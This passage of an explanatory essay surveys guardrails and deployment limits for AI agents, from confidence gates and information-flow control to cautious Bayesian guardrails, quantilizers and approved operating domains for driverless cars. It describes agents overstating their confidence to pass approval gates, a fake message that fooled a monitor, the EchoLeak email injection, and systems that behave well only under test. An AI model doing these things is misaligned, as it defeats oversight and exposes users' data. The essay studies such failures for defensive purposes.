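With p at 70% and r at 90%, the right-hand side is 0.04 w_C, so the penalty has to weigh at least 25 times as much as the reward to keep the report truthful. With p at 89%, it has to weigh 10,000 times as much. Reports are hardest to keep truthful when p is just below the threshold, and exaggeration is also hard to detect there. By the bound Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 observed outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 20 percentage points with 5% error rates, but detecting one of 5 points takes about 2,400. They report that experiments with three families of open-weight models supported their predictions.

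How much this matters for a real agent depends on several assumptions.

- **The agent scores itself.** CORA's Guardian is a separate model, and Lovén and colleagues agree that a critic trained only for accuracy has no reason to inflate its score. The critic must know the action's chance of success, however, and its mistakes near the threshold let unsuitable actions through. Someone can also mislead it. Zabolotnii cites a test in which a fake user message lowered a monitor's average risk score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of 10, and 12 of 30 attempts got below the threshold of 3.
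- **Calibration holds for each action.** Ordinary calibration only requires that actions reported at 90% succeed 90% of the time. An agent could meet that standard by reporting its average success rate for everything, and if the average clears the gate, the trilemma disappears. But the gate then can't tell good actions from bad ones, so the stricter definition is the right one for this purpose.
- **The overseer does not adjust.** An overseer who knows the training weights can raise the threshold by √(w_A R / w_C) to allow for exaggeration. If the penalty weighs 100 times as much as the reward, a gate set at 90% approves exactly the actions with at least an 80% chance of success. Their stated confidence is wrong, but the decisions are right. This works only while the raised threshold stays at or below 100%. For a true standard of 99%, the penalty would have to weigh 10,000 times as much as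 the reward.
- **Some useful actions fall below the standard.** A more capable agent has fewer of them, so it loses less autonomy by reporting truthfully.

The trilemma is therefore a good argument against letting an agent's own confidence decide whether it may act, especially when the standard is high. It doesn't show that a separate gate must fail. Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, a separate critic and an enforced rule that doubtful tasks go to a competent person. Both keep the agent helpful and calibrated, and reduce its autonomy only by the share of actions the gate would have blocked anyway.

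### Stronger enforcement and fewer approvals

A developer who blocks one kind of harm by other means can loosen the gate, which reduces interruptions. CORA's Goal-Lock shows this on a small scale. Without it, Feng and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the 5% limit, and harmful executions still rose from 2.4% to 4.2%. But Goal-Lock is only an instruction to a model, so an attacker may find a way around it.

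Information-flow control is a stricter way to protect an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads. Ordinary software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted too. Before a consequential action, the software checks whether the agent decided on it using only trusted data. For actions that send data out, it can instead check whether every recipient is allowed to read it. If neither check succeeds, a person has to approve the action. If the labels and policies are right, hidden instructions cannot cause a consequential action without a person's approval.

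FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, stores untrusted text in variables so that the agent isn't marked as untrusted as soon as it reads an email, as it would be in a simpler system. The agent can pass a variable to a tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about it, without seeing the text. If the agent opens the variable, its later actions need approval. PRUDENTIA, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent these rules so that it can plan around them. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a whole document, so an email that lists ten tasks needs one endorsement instead of ten separate approvals.

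Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. These results are for OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approvals in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
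| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison, because the attacks' hidden instructions no longer disrupted its work.

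The system can avoid many approvals compared with an agent that asks before every consequential action, but none compared with one that acts freely. When nobody was there to approve actions, earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents. WASP is also an easy case because its tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, don't require the agent to read untrusted text. Endorsing a document is risky too, because if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the system treats that instruction as trusted.

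People may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without thinking. CASEL's simulation leaves out this effect because it fixes the success rate of human review at 96%.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that security can make agents more capable. It proposes an operating-system layer that the agent cannot bypass, which checks the agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions. Most current safeguards, the paper argues, are optional add-ons that run alongside the agent. Operators who don't trust them keep agents off the web, allow only listed plug-ins, and require a person at each checkpoint. If operators knew the boundary would hold, they could give agents access to more tools. This is a prediction about operators' behavior, and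 the approval counts on AgentDojo give it some support for one kind of attack.

Kolluri and colleagues state that information-flow control can replace human approval only for security, because it does nothing about a model's own mistakes. The bill-paying assistant, for example, has to read the amount from an emailed bill, which is untrusted, so every payment would need the user's endorsement or approval. The developer could avoid this by labelling bills from the utility's own site as trusted. The assistant could then pay them alone, but if it misread ₹1,850 as ₹8,850, the label check would let the payment through. To catch that error, the developer would need a limit on the amount or a gate that scores the payment itself.

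## Guarding against harms that are not in the data

A threshold calibrated on past cases gives little assurance against a harm that none of those cases contain. Suppose the bill-paying assistant has paid 3,000 bills correctly, and none came with a notice that the utility had changed its bank account. Fraudsters then start sending such notices. The past bills provide no evidence about whether these notices are genuine, and more bills of the same kind would not help. A calibrated gate on the assistant's actions would not help either, because it would be calibrated on the same bills.

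Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume conditions will change, because powerful AI will itself create new situations. They add that testing cannot easily rule out a system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

A guardrail can use many theories of how the world works, weight each by how well it explains the data, and block an action if any plausible theory predicts too much harm.

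### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee of experts. Each expert has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. The true risk therefore cannot be higher than the committee's highest estimate. Averaging the estimates instead may hide a correct warning from a minority.

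The guardrail leaves out the least likely theories. It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on the data to get a posterior probability. It then ranks the theories from most to least likely, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if any theory it has kept gives a probability of harm above a threshold C.

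Here is an invented example, in which the assistant has to decide whether to pay into a utility's new account.

| Theory about notices of new bank details | Posterior | Share of running total | Chance that the payment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are as reliable as ordinary bills | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Utilities sometimes mistype the details | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Fraudsters send a few of them | 9% | 9% | 2% |
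| Fraudsters send many of them | 1% | 1% | 40% |

Let C be 1%. The average chance of a wrong payment, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.79%, so a guardrail that averages would allow the payment. With α at 20%, the cautious guardrail keeps only the top two theories and also allows it. With α at 5%, it also keeps the third theory, so it rejects the payment.

To get a guarantee, the developer has to choose α small enough that the true theory stays in the set. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the permitted chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

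α < δP(i\*)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, however long the system runs. Throughout that time,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

and the guardrail rejects every action whose true probability of harm is above C.

The proof treats the inverse of the true theory's posterior like a share price. This number never rises on average as data come in. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

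If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.05%. If the prior is one in a million, α has to be below one in 20 million. A developer who considers more theories is more likely to include the true one, but usually has to give it a smaller prior. A smaller prior requires a smaller α, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

The guarantee doesn't require independent data, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. It can also cover tampering with the data. Suppose one theory is that a record shows real harm, and another is that it shows only what somebody recorded. The two theories predict the same data as long as the records of harm are accurate, and with a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

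The limit C applies to each action separately, so the risk still compounds over a long run.

### An experiment with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There were 10 actions, each described by 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determined which features counted toward the reward, and an action's average reward was the number of those features it had. The 1,024 possible rules served as the theories and started out equally likely.

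If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent favoured high rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety, just as a company's pursuit of profit might conflict with it. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cautious, α near 0 | Rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward |
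| Cautious, middling α | Performed much like averaging, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent |
| Average over all theories | No explosions when C was small, but frequent ones when it was larger |
| Given the true rule | Almost no explosions when C was small, but many when C was 10% |

With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything even at the larger values of C. With α near 1 and C at 10%, explosions happened so early that they also reduced the total reward.

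Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the proof gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.1%, and 95% confidence requires α below 0.005%. In these results, the guarantee therefore applied only where the guardrail blocked almost everything. At intermediate values of α, the agent could do more, but the guardrail had no guarantee and no clear advantage over a simple average.

In a separate test without explosions, guardrails with a larger α gave estimates at least as high as the true risk far more often than the proof guaranteed, mostly because they overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. But they usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of harm. A developer should therefore check the estimates for dangerous actions separately.

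### Limits for one answer and for the whole system

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets one risk limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment, because small risks add up. The paper's Predictor is a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims somebody made, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Ordinary software around the model releases or withholds each answer.

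That software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a named harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold or more. The paper calls this threshold α, but it limits harm, as C does in the earlier paper. The system-level limit, A_safe, caps how much the whole deployment can raise the log-odds of harm compared with a system that never answers.

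Suppose the harm has a one in 10,000 chance if the system never answers, and each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds. One answer raises the risk by about a tenth, to 1.1 in 10,000. If the effects add up, 100 such answers multiply the odds by about 22,000 and raise the risk to 69%. To keep the total increase in log-odds at 0.1, the developer would have to limit the increase from each answer to 0.001. The effects may combine in other ways, and a developer has to establish how they combine before dividing a total limit among the answers.

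The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty* concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one whose deployment would exceed A_safe despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training starts, some share of the Predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply it by. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.1%. Lowering A_safe means more Predictors count as dangerous, so R_shell may rise. If it does, the developer would be promising a lower level of harm, but with less confidence.

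Nobody can compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that can cause severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is unreliable without it. If one mistaken belief caused all the errors, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, the chance could be close to 1%.

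The theorem also measures safety relative to the best estimate the data support. If the data contain too little about a hazard, even an honest Predictor may miss it. The limit on each answer doesn't ensure that a perfectly honest Predictor would stay within A_safe, so the developer has to show that separately.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer relies on a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, rather than on theories of the world. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which described the idea in *New paper* (2015). The agent ranks the actions by how useful they look and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. When q is 1, it picks from the whole distribution, and as q approaches 0, it picks the action that looks best.

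No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected harm from the agent's choice is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from a choice drawn from that distribution, even if nobody has specified what the harm is.

Suppose an agent is trying to cut a household's expenses. It has 1,000 plans that a person is equally likely to come up with, and their estimated savings are spread evenly from ₹0 to ₹10,000. One plan also lets the home insurance lapse, at an expected loss of ₹1,000,000 that the estimates leave out. In the worst case, this plan has the highest estimated savings.

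| Top fraction q | Average estimated savings | Worst chance of the bad plan | Worst expected loss | Savings minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹5,000 | 0.1% | ₹1,000 | ₹4,000 |
| 0.5 | ₹7,500 | 0.2% | ₹2,000 | ₹5,500 |
| 0.1 | ₹9,500 | 1% | ₹10,000 | −₹500 |
| 0.01 | ₹9,950 | 10% | ₹100,000 | −₹90,050 |
| Best-looking plan only | ₹10,000 | 100% | ₹1,000,000 | −₹990,000 |

Choosing from the top half gives the best guaranteed result in the table. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds only ₹450 in savings but makes the worst expected loss ten times larger.

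*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The people whose behaviour the agent copies must rarely cause the harm. If they seldom face the situation in question, their record is weak evidence of how they would act in it.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. If the agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The developer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, as in the example.

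Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also found that a quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee if there is a limit to how far the score can understate an action's true value. If there is only a limit to how far the score can overstate that value, either copying the trusted distribution or picking the best-looking action gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither error is limited, only copying gives any guarantee.

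In tests on three simple games with misleading scores, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation of human players in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the tested quantilizers only approximate a true quantilizer, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

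*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of mild optimisation because it restricts all of an agent's planning, which reduces performance too much. The size of the loss depends on how common good plans are. In the household example, choosing from the top half gives up a quarter of the best estimated savings. For a task where only one plan in a million works, such as finding a new drug, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 would almost always fail.

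### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a similar caution to the agent's own planning. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. If a mentor, such as a human expert, seems likely to do much better, or if every plan looks worthless in the worst case, the agent may let the mentor act.

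"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent can imagine a world identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, no data can distinguish the two worlds, so the imagined world's probability stays a fixed fraction of the real one's. If the agent's pessimism, β, is high enough, the agent always includes the imagined world among those it considers, and so avoids the event. This works even for harms that nobody has described.

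The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior of 1%, and the imagined one a thousandth of that, 95% confidence requires β to be at least 0.9999995. In practice, the prior can become larger if the mentor first acts alone for a while.

The same argument applies to harmless events. A very pessimistic bill-paying agent might leave the first payment to any new company to its mentor. Once the mentor had paid and nothing terrible had followed, the agent could rule out the imagined world in which that payment was disastrous. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

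The three methods trade caution against usefulness with a single number each.

| Method | Most cautious setting | Least cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious guardrail | α near 0, which keeps nearly every theory | α at 1, which keeps only the likeliest |
| Quantilizer | q at 1, which copies the trusted distribution | q near 0, which picks the best-looking action |
| Pessimistic agent | β near 1, which keeps nearly every model | β near 0, which keeps only the likeliest |

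### Missing theories, computation and overcaution

The guarantee fails if the true theory is not among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an observer of a fair coin who considers only that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the observer switches forever between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other. The researchers could list every possible rule for the bandit, but nobody can list every way that fraudsters, banks and software might behave. A real guardrail would therefore have to work with partial theories, and how to get a valid bound from those is an open problem.

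Computing the posterior is also hard. A bandit with 10 features has 1,024 theories, but one with 100 features has about 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and search for cautious theories. The bound would then depend on the network's accuracy, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Computing the posterior is also difficult for Cohen and Hutter's agent, which they say is practical only with very simple models of the world.

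Nothing yet limits how overcautious the guardrail can be. Some theories fit any amount of past data and still predict harm from safe actions. For example, a theory that all electronic payments will start failing tomorrow fits past data as well as the true theory does, so the data cannot make it relatively less probable, and it may stay in the set indefinitely. The guardrail can warn of a new kind of fraud for the same reason. To keep the useful warning and drop the absurd one, the developer has to give the theories behind them different priors, and the data so far cannot show whether those priors are right. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions could reduce overcaution, but have not proved a limit.

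### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Bengio and colleagues designed their guardrail as one part of a larger programme. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and would ideally follow public deliberation about risk. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Its result may be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing increases. Developers would have to provide this evidence themselves for systems above a certain level of risk.

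Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports investing in theory, though a bridge is far easier to model than a society of people and AI agents.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

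ARIA has since cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

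The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The proof would cover only attacks that break a written rule. Such rules are much easier to write for a firewall than for an agent that could cause harm in ways nobody has thought of. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will need to focus on checking the specifications and assumptions.

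## Restricting where, for whom and for what a system is used

A developer who cannot foresee every harm can still keep a system to conditions in which it has a good record. Drawing up this deployment envelope takes five steps:

1. List the conditions that could change how often the system causes harm, such as the weather for a car or the patient's age for a medical test.
2. Gather evidence for each condition, and for combinations that may be harder than their parts.
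3. Exclude the conditions in which the evidence does not support the harm bound.
4. Build a check that detects when the system is about to leave the envelope.
5. Choose a safe fallback for when it does, such as stopping or handing over to a person.

Testing a system in every combination of conditions can take many trials. With four kinds of road, four kinds of weather, day and night, and three speed ranges, a car can face 96 combinations. If each needed 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer would have to run 288,000. A car that drives only on dry motorways, by day and at low speed, would need 3,000. Engineers can reduce the number by arguing that some combinations are alike, but the guarantee then depends on that argument.

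The fourth step matters because some cases will come from outside the envelope anyway:

harm from outside = share of cases outside × share of those the check misses × harm rate among them

Suppose 1% of the bills that reach the bill-paying assistant fall outside its envelope, and it would pay 20% of those incorrectly. Without a check, these errors would affect 0.2% of all bills, about as many as the original guarantee allowed for bills inside the envelope. A check that catches nine in ten of the bills outside the envelope would cut this to 0.02%.

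### The operational design domain

Engineers who work on automated driving use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system may operate. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, says a manufacturer has to describe where the car may drive, on what kinds of road and at what speeds, in what weather and light, and among which other road users.

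The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the residual risk is not unreasonable. The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent person but set no numerical limit on harm. Because the manufacturer proposes the envelope and supplies the evidence, the authority mainly has to judge whether the evidence covers the whole envelope.

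### A traffic-jam system with a rising speed limit

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system. It drives by itself in certain conditions, while the person in the driver's seat may watch a film but must take over when asked. Germany's vehicle authority first approved it in December 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, as DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported. Later approvals set different limits.

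| Approval | Roads | Top speed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, December 2021 | Motorways | 60 km/h | Traffic jams and heavy traffic |
| California, June 2023 | Highways in named regions | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Daylight, with no construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain or heavy fog |
| Germany, December 2024 | Motorways | 95 km/h | Right-hand lane, a vehicle in front, above 4 °C |

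The California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, also required owners to watch a video about the system before Mercedes-Benz would activate it.

The German approvals followed the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which specifies detection and fallback in detail. A driver can switch the system on only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be wearing a seat belt and available, the system must pass a self-check, and the weather must be suitable. The car counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, in the last 30 seconds.

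When one of these conditions lapses, the car signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts braking to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal. If it starts after ten seconds and brakes at the regulation's usual limit of 4 m/s², it travels about 200 metres between the signal and standstill at 60 km/h, about 350 metres at 95 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the signal has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

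The regulation originally capped the speed at 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous when the surrounding traffic is fast, so a manufacturer that wants approval for higher speeds has to build a better fallback as well as supply more evidence.

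For the 95 km/h approval, engineers from the testing company TÜV Rheinland analysed the system and drove it on test tracks and public roads. Their report to the German authority was almost 150 pages long and included a risk analysis, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). That announcement gives no failure rate or test mileage, so an outsider cannot tell what limit on harm the evidence supports. Cars already on the road received the higher speed through a software update, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024).

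The permitted operating conditions were still too restrictive for most buyers. S&P Global (2026) attributes the disappointment with Level 3 systems in Germany, which cost €6,000 to €7,000, to their limited usefulness and frequent deactivation. BMW removed its version from the 7 Series in 2026, citing limited benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *BMW removes Level 3 from 7 Series*. Mercedes-Benz made a similar decision for the new S-Class. WardsAuto reports that American buyers will instead get a driver-assistance system that also handles city traffic.

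The driver has to supervise the new system at all times. Buyers get a car that helps in many more places, but they lose the manufacturer's promise to take responsibility for the driving in a few places. Whether this makes the roads safer depends on how well drivers supervise the system, whereas approving Drive Pilot did not require any assumption about that.

### Motorways for a driverless taxi

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, so the company relies more on choosing where they go. It added freeways in stages. In January 2025, two months after launching its service in Los Angeles, it announced that employees would start riding on the city's freeways (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Waymo opened freeway rides to paying passengers in November 2025, after more than a year of offering them to employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San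 José Airport*.

Waymo's November 2025 freeway launch covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and began with a limited number of riders. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites as evidence millions of freeway miles, "comprehensive testing" and cooperation with safety officials. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that a year later Waymo also drove on freeways in Miami and Austin, bringing the total to five of its 13 areas.

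On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving on freeways there after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones, calling its operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only to California, but within a week Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every state. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California.

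Millions of freeway miles can include very few in construction zones. If such zones made up 1% of the distance, three million miles would include 30,000 construction-zone miles. Even if the car never entered a closed area in those miles, that would show only that it does so less than about once per 10,000 construction-zone miles. The permit for Drive Pilot had excluded construction zones and flooded roads. Waymo could avoid some planned roadworks by choosing another route, but a taxi already on a freeway cannot always avoid a crew that has just closed a lane.

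Starting with employees also protects only the people who would otherwise ride in the car. Road workers and other drivers face the same risk whoever is inside.

### A retinal scanner that can decline to answer

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first AI device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A member of staff photographs the patient's retinas with a specified camera. The software then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for screening in 12 months. If the images are too poor to read, it reports that instead. Staff can retake them, and refer the patient to a specialist if the new images are no better.

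The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and those who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It also excludes pregnant women, because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy, and even a correct negative result could be dangerous if they were not screened again for a year.

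Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. The device could not read the images of 33 (3.9%) of the 852 patients whose eyes experts could grade. Among the other 819, it detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%.

The device cleared 581 patients, 25 of whom (4.3%) had the disease. It sent the other 271, including those with unreadable images, to a specialist, so it settled 68% of cases by itself. Sensitivity is the less certain figure because it comes from only 198 patients. Its 95% confidence interval is about 82% to 91%.

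The software can check the quality of an image but cannot detect pregnancy from it, so the clinic has to ask the patient. The guarantee therefore depends on staff applying the exclusions, and the trial's accuracy figures do not measure how reliably busy clinics do that.

### Levels of autonomy for software agents

The envelope of a software agent depends largely on its tools and on how involved its user is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The last column gives examples for the bill-paying assistant.

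| Level | User's role | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds the amount due when the user asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the bills with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the payments, asking for the user's preferences as it goes |
| 4 | Approver | Pays by itself, but asks before consequential payments or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Pays everything, while the user can only watch or switch it off |

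A developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. For example, the developer can require a very capable agent to get approval before every step, and can safely let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day unsupervised.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case" (evidence that the agent stays at or below that level), and the certifier would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent was given a new tool or environment, though renewal could be quick for a small change.

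This would help stop a developer from quietly adding a tool to an agent after it was tested. However, the test they sketch measures the wrong thing for safety. The evaluator first runs the agent without help, then increases the help until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. A clumsy agent could get a low level because it fails when left alone, even if nothing prevents it from acting alone. A certificate meant to limit harm would also have to test whether the agent ever acts when it should have waited.

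An agent's autonomy level is also a poor measure of its risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval from the user first. The risks are much the same if the user approves everything.

### Least autonomy

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes a coding agent that by default has no network access and can edit files only in its current workspace. Such limits work whether the agent makes a mistake, follows an attacker's instruction or pursues a goal of its own, so setting them doesn't require estimating how likely each is.

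Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face extended this reasoning to autonomy in 2025. They argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as people give up more control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for work so complex that a person's corrections would make it worse.

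The case for least privilege is stronger than the case for least autonomy. Removing a tool the agent never needs has no downside, whereas every extra approval takes someone's time and adds to confirmation fatigue. Developers should therefore remove unneeded tools first and reserve approvals for actions whose harm no other limit can contain.

### Limits on tools, spending and irreversible acts

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, includes permission checks, isolated environments and budgets for money, computing and time among the available controls. A cap of ₹2,000 on each payment still lets a faulty assistant pay out ₹2,000 fifty times. If ordinary software also enforces a limit of ₹15,000 a month, the user cannot lose more than that in a month, whatever goes wrong. But a million users with the same faulty assistant could together lose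 ₹15 billion a month, so the company also needs a way to halt every copy at once.

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could send a specially written email that caused the assistant to expose private data, without the user clicking on anything. An agent carries this risk only if it can both read content from untrusted sources and send data out. An envelope should therefore list the permitted combinations of tools as well as the permitted tools.

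A delay can make some irreversible acts reversible for a time. If the wallet holds each payment for a day and notifies the user, the user can cancel a wrong one. The delay does little harm when a bill is due next week, but it means a bill due today will be paid late.

Stopping can be an unsafe fallback for an agent. An agent that cancels a home insurance policy and stops before buying the new one leaves the household uninsured. The developer can avoid this by having the agent buy the new policy first. Another option is for the agent to continue with less autonomy. Amazon Web Services recommends in its Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix that a system do this automatically when it detects a security problem.

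### How envelopes fail

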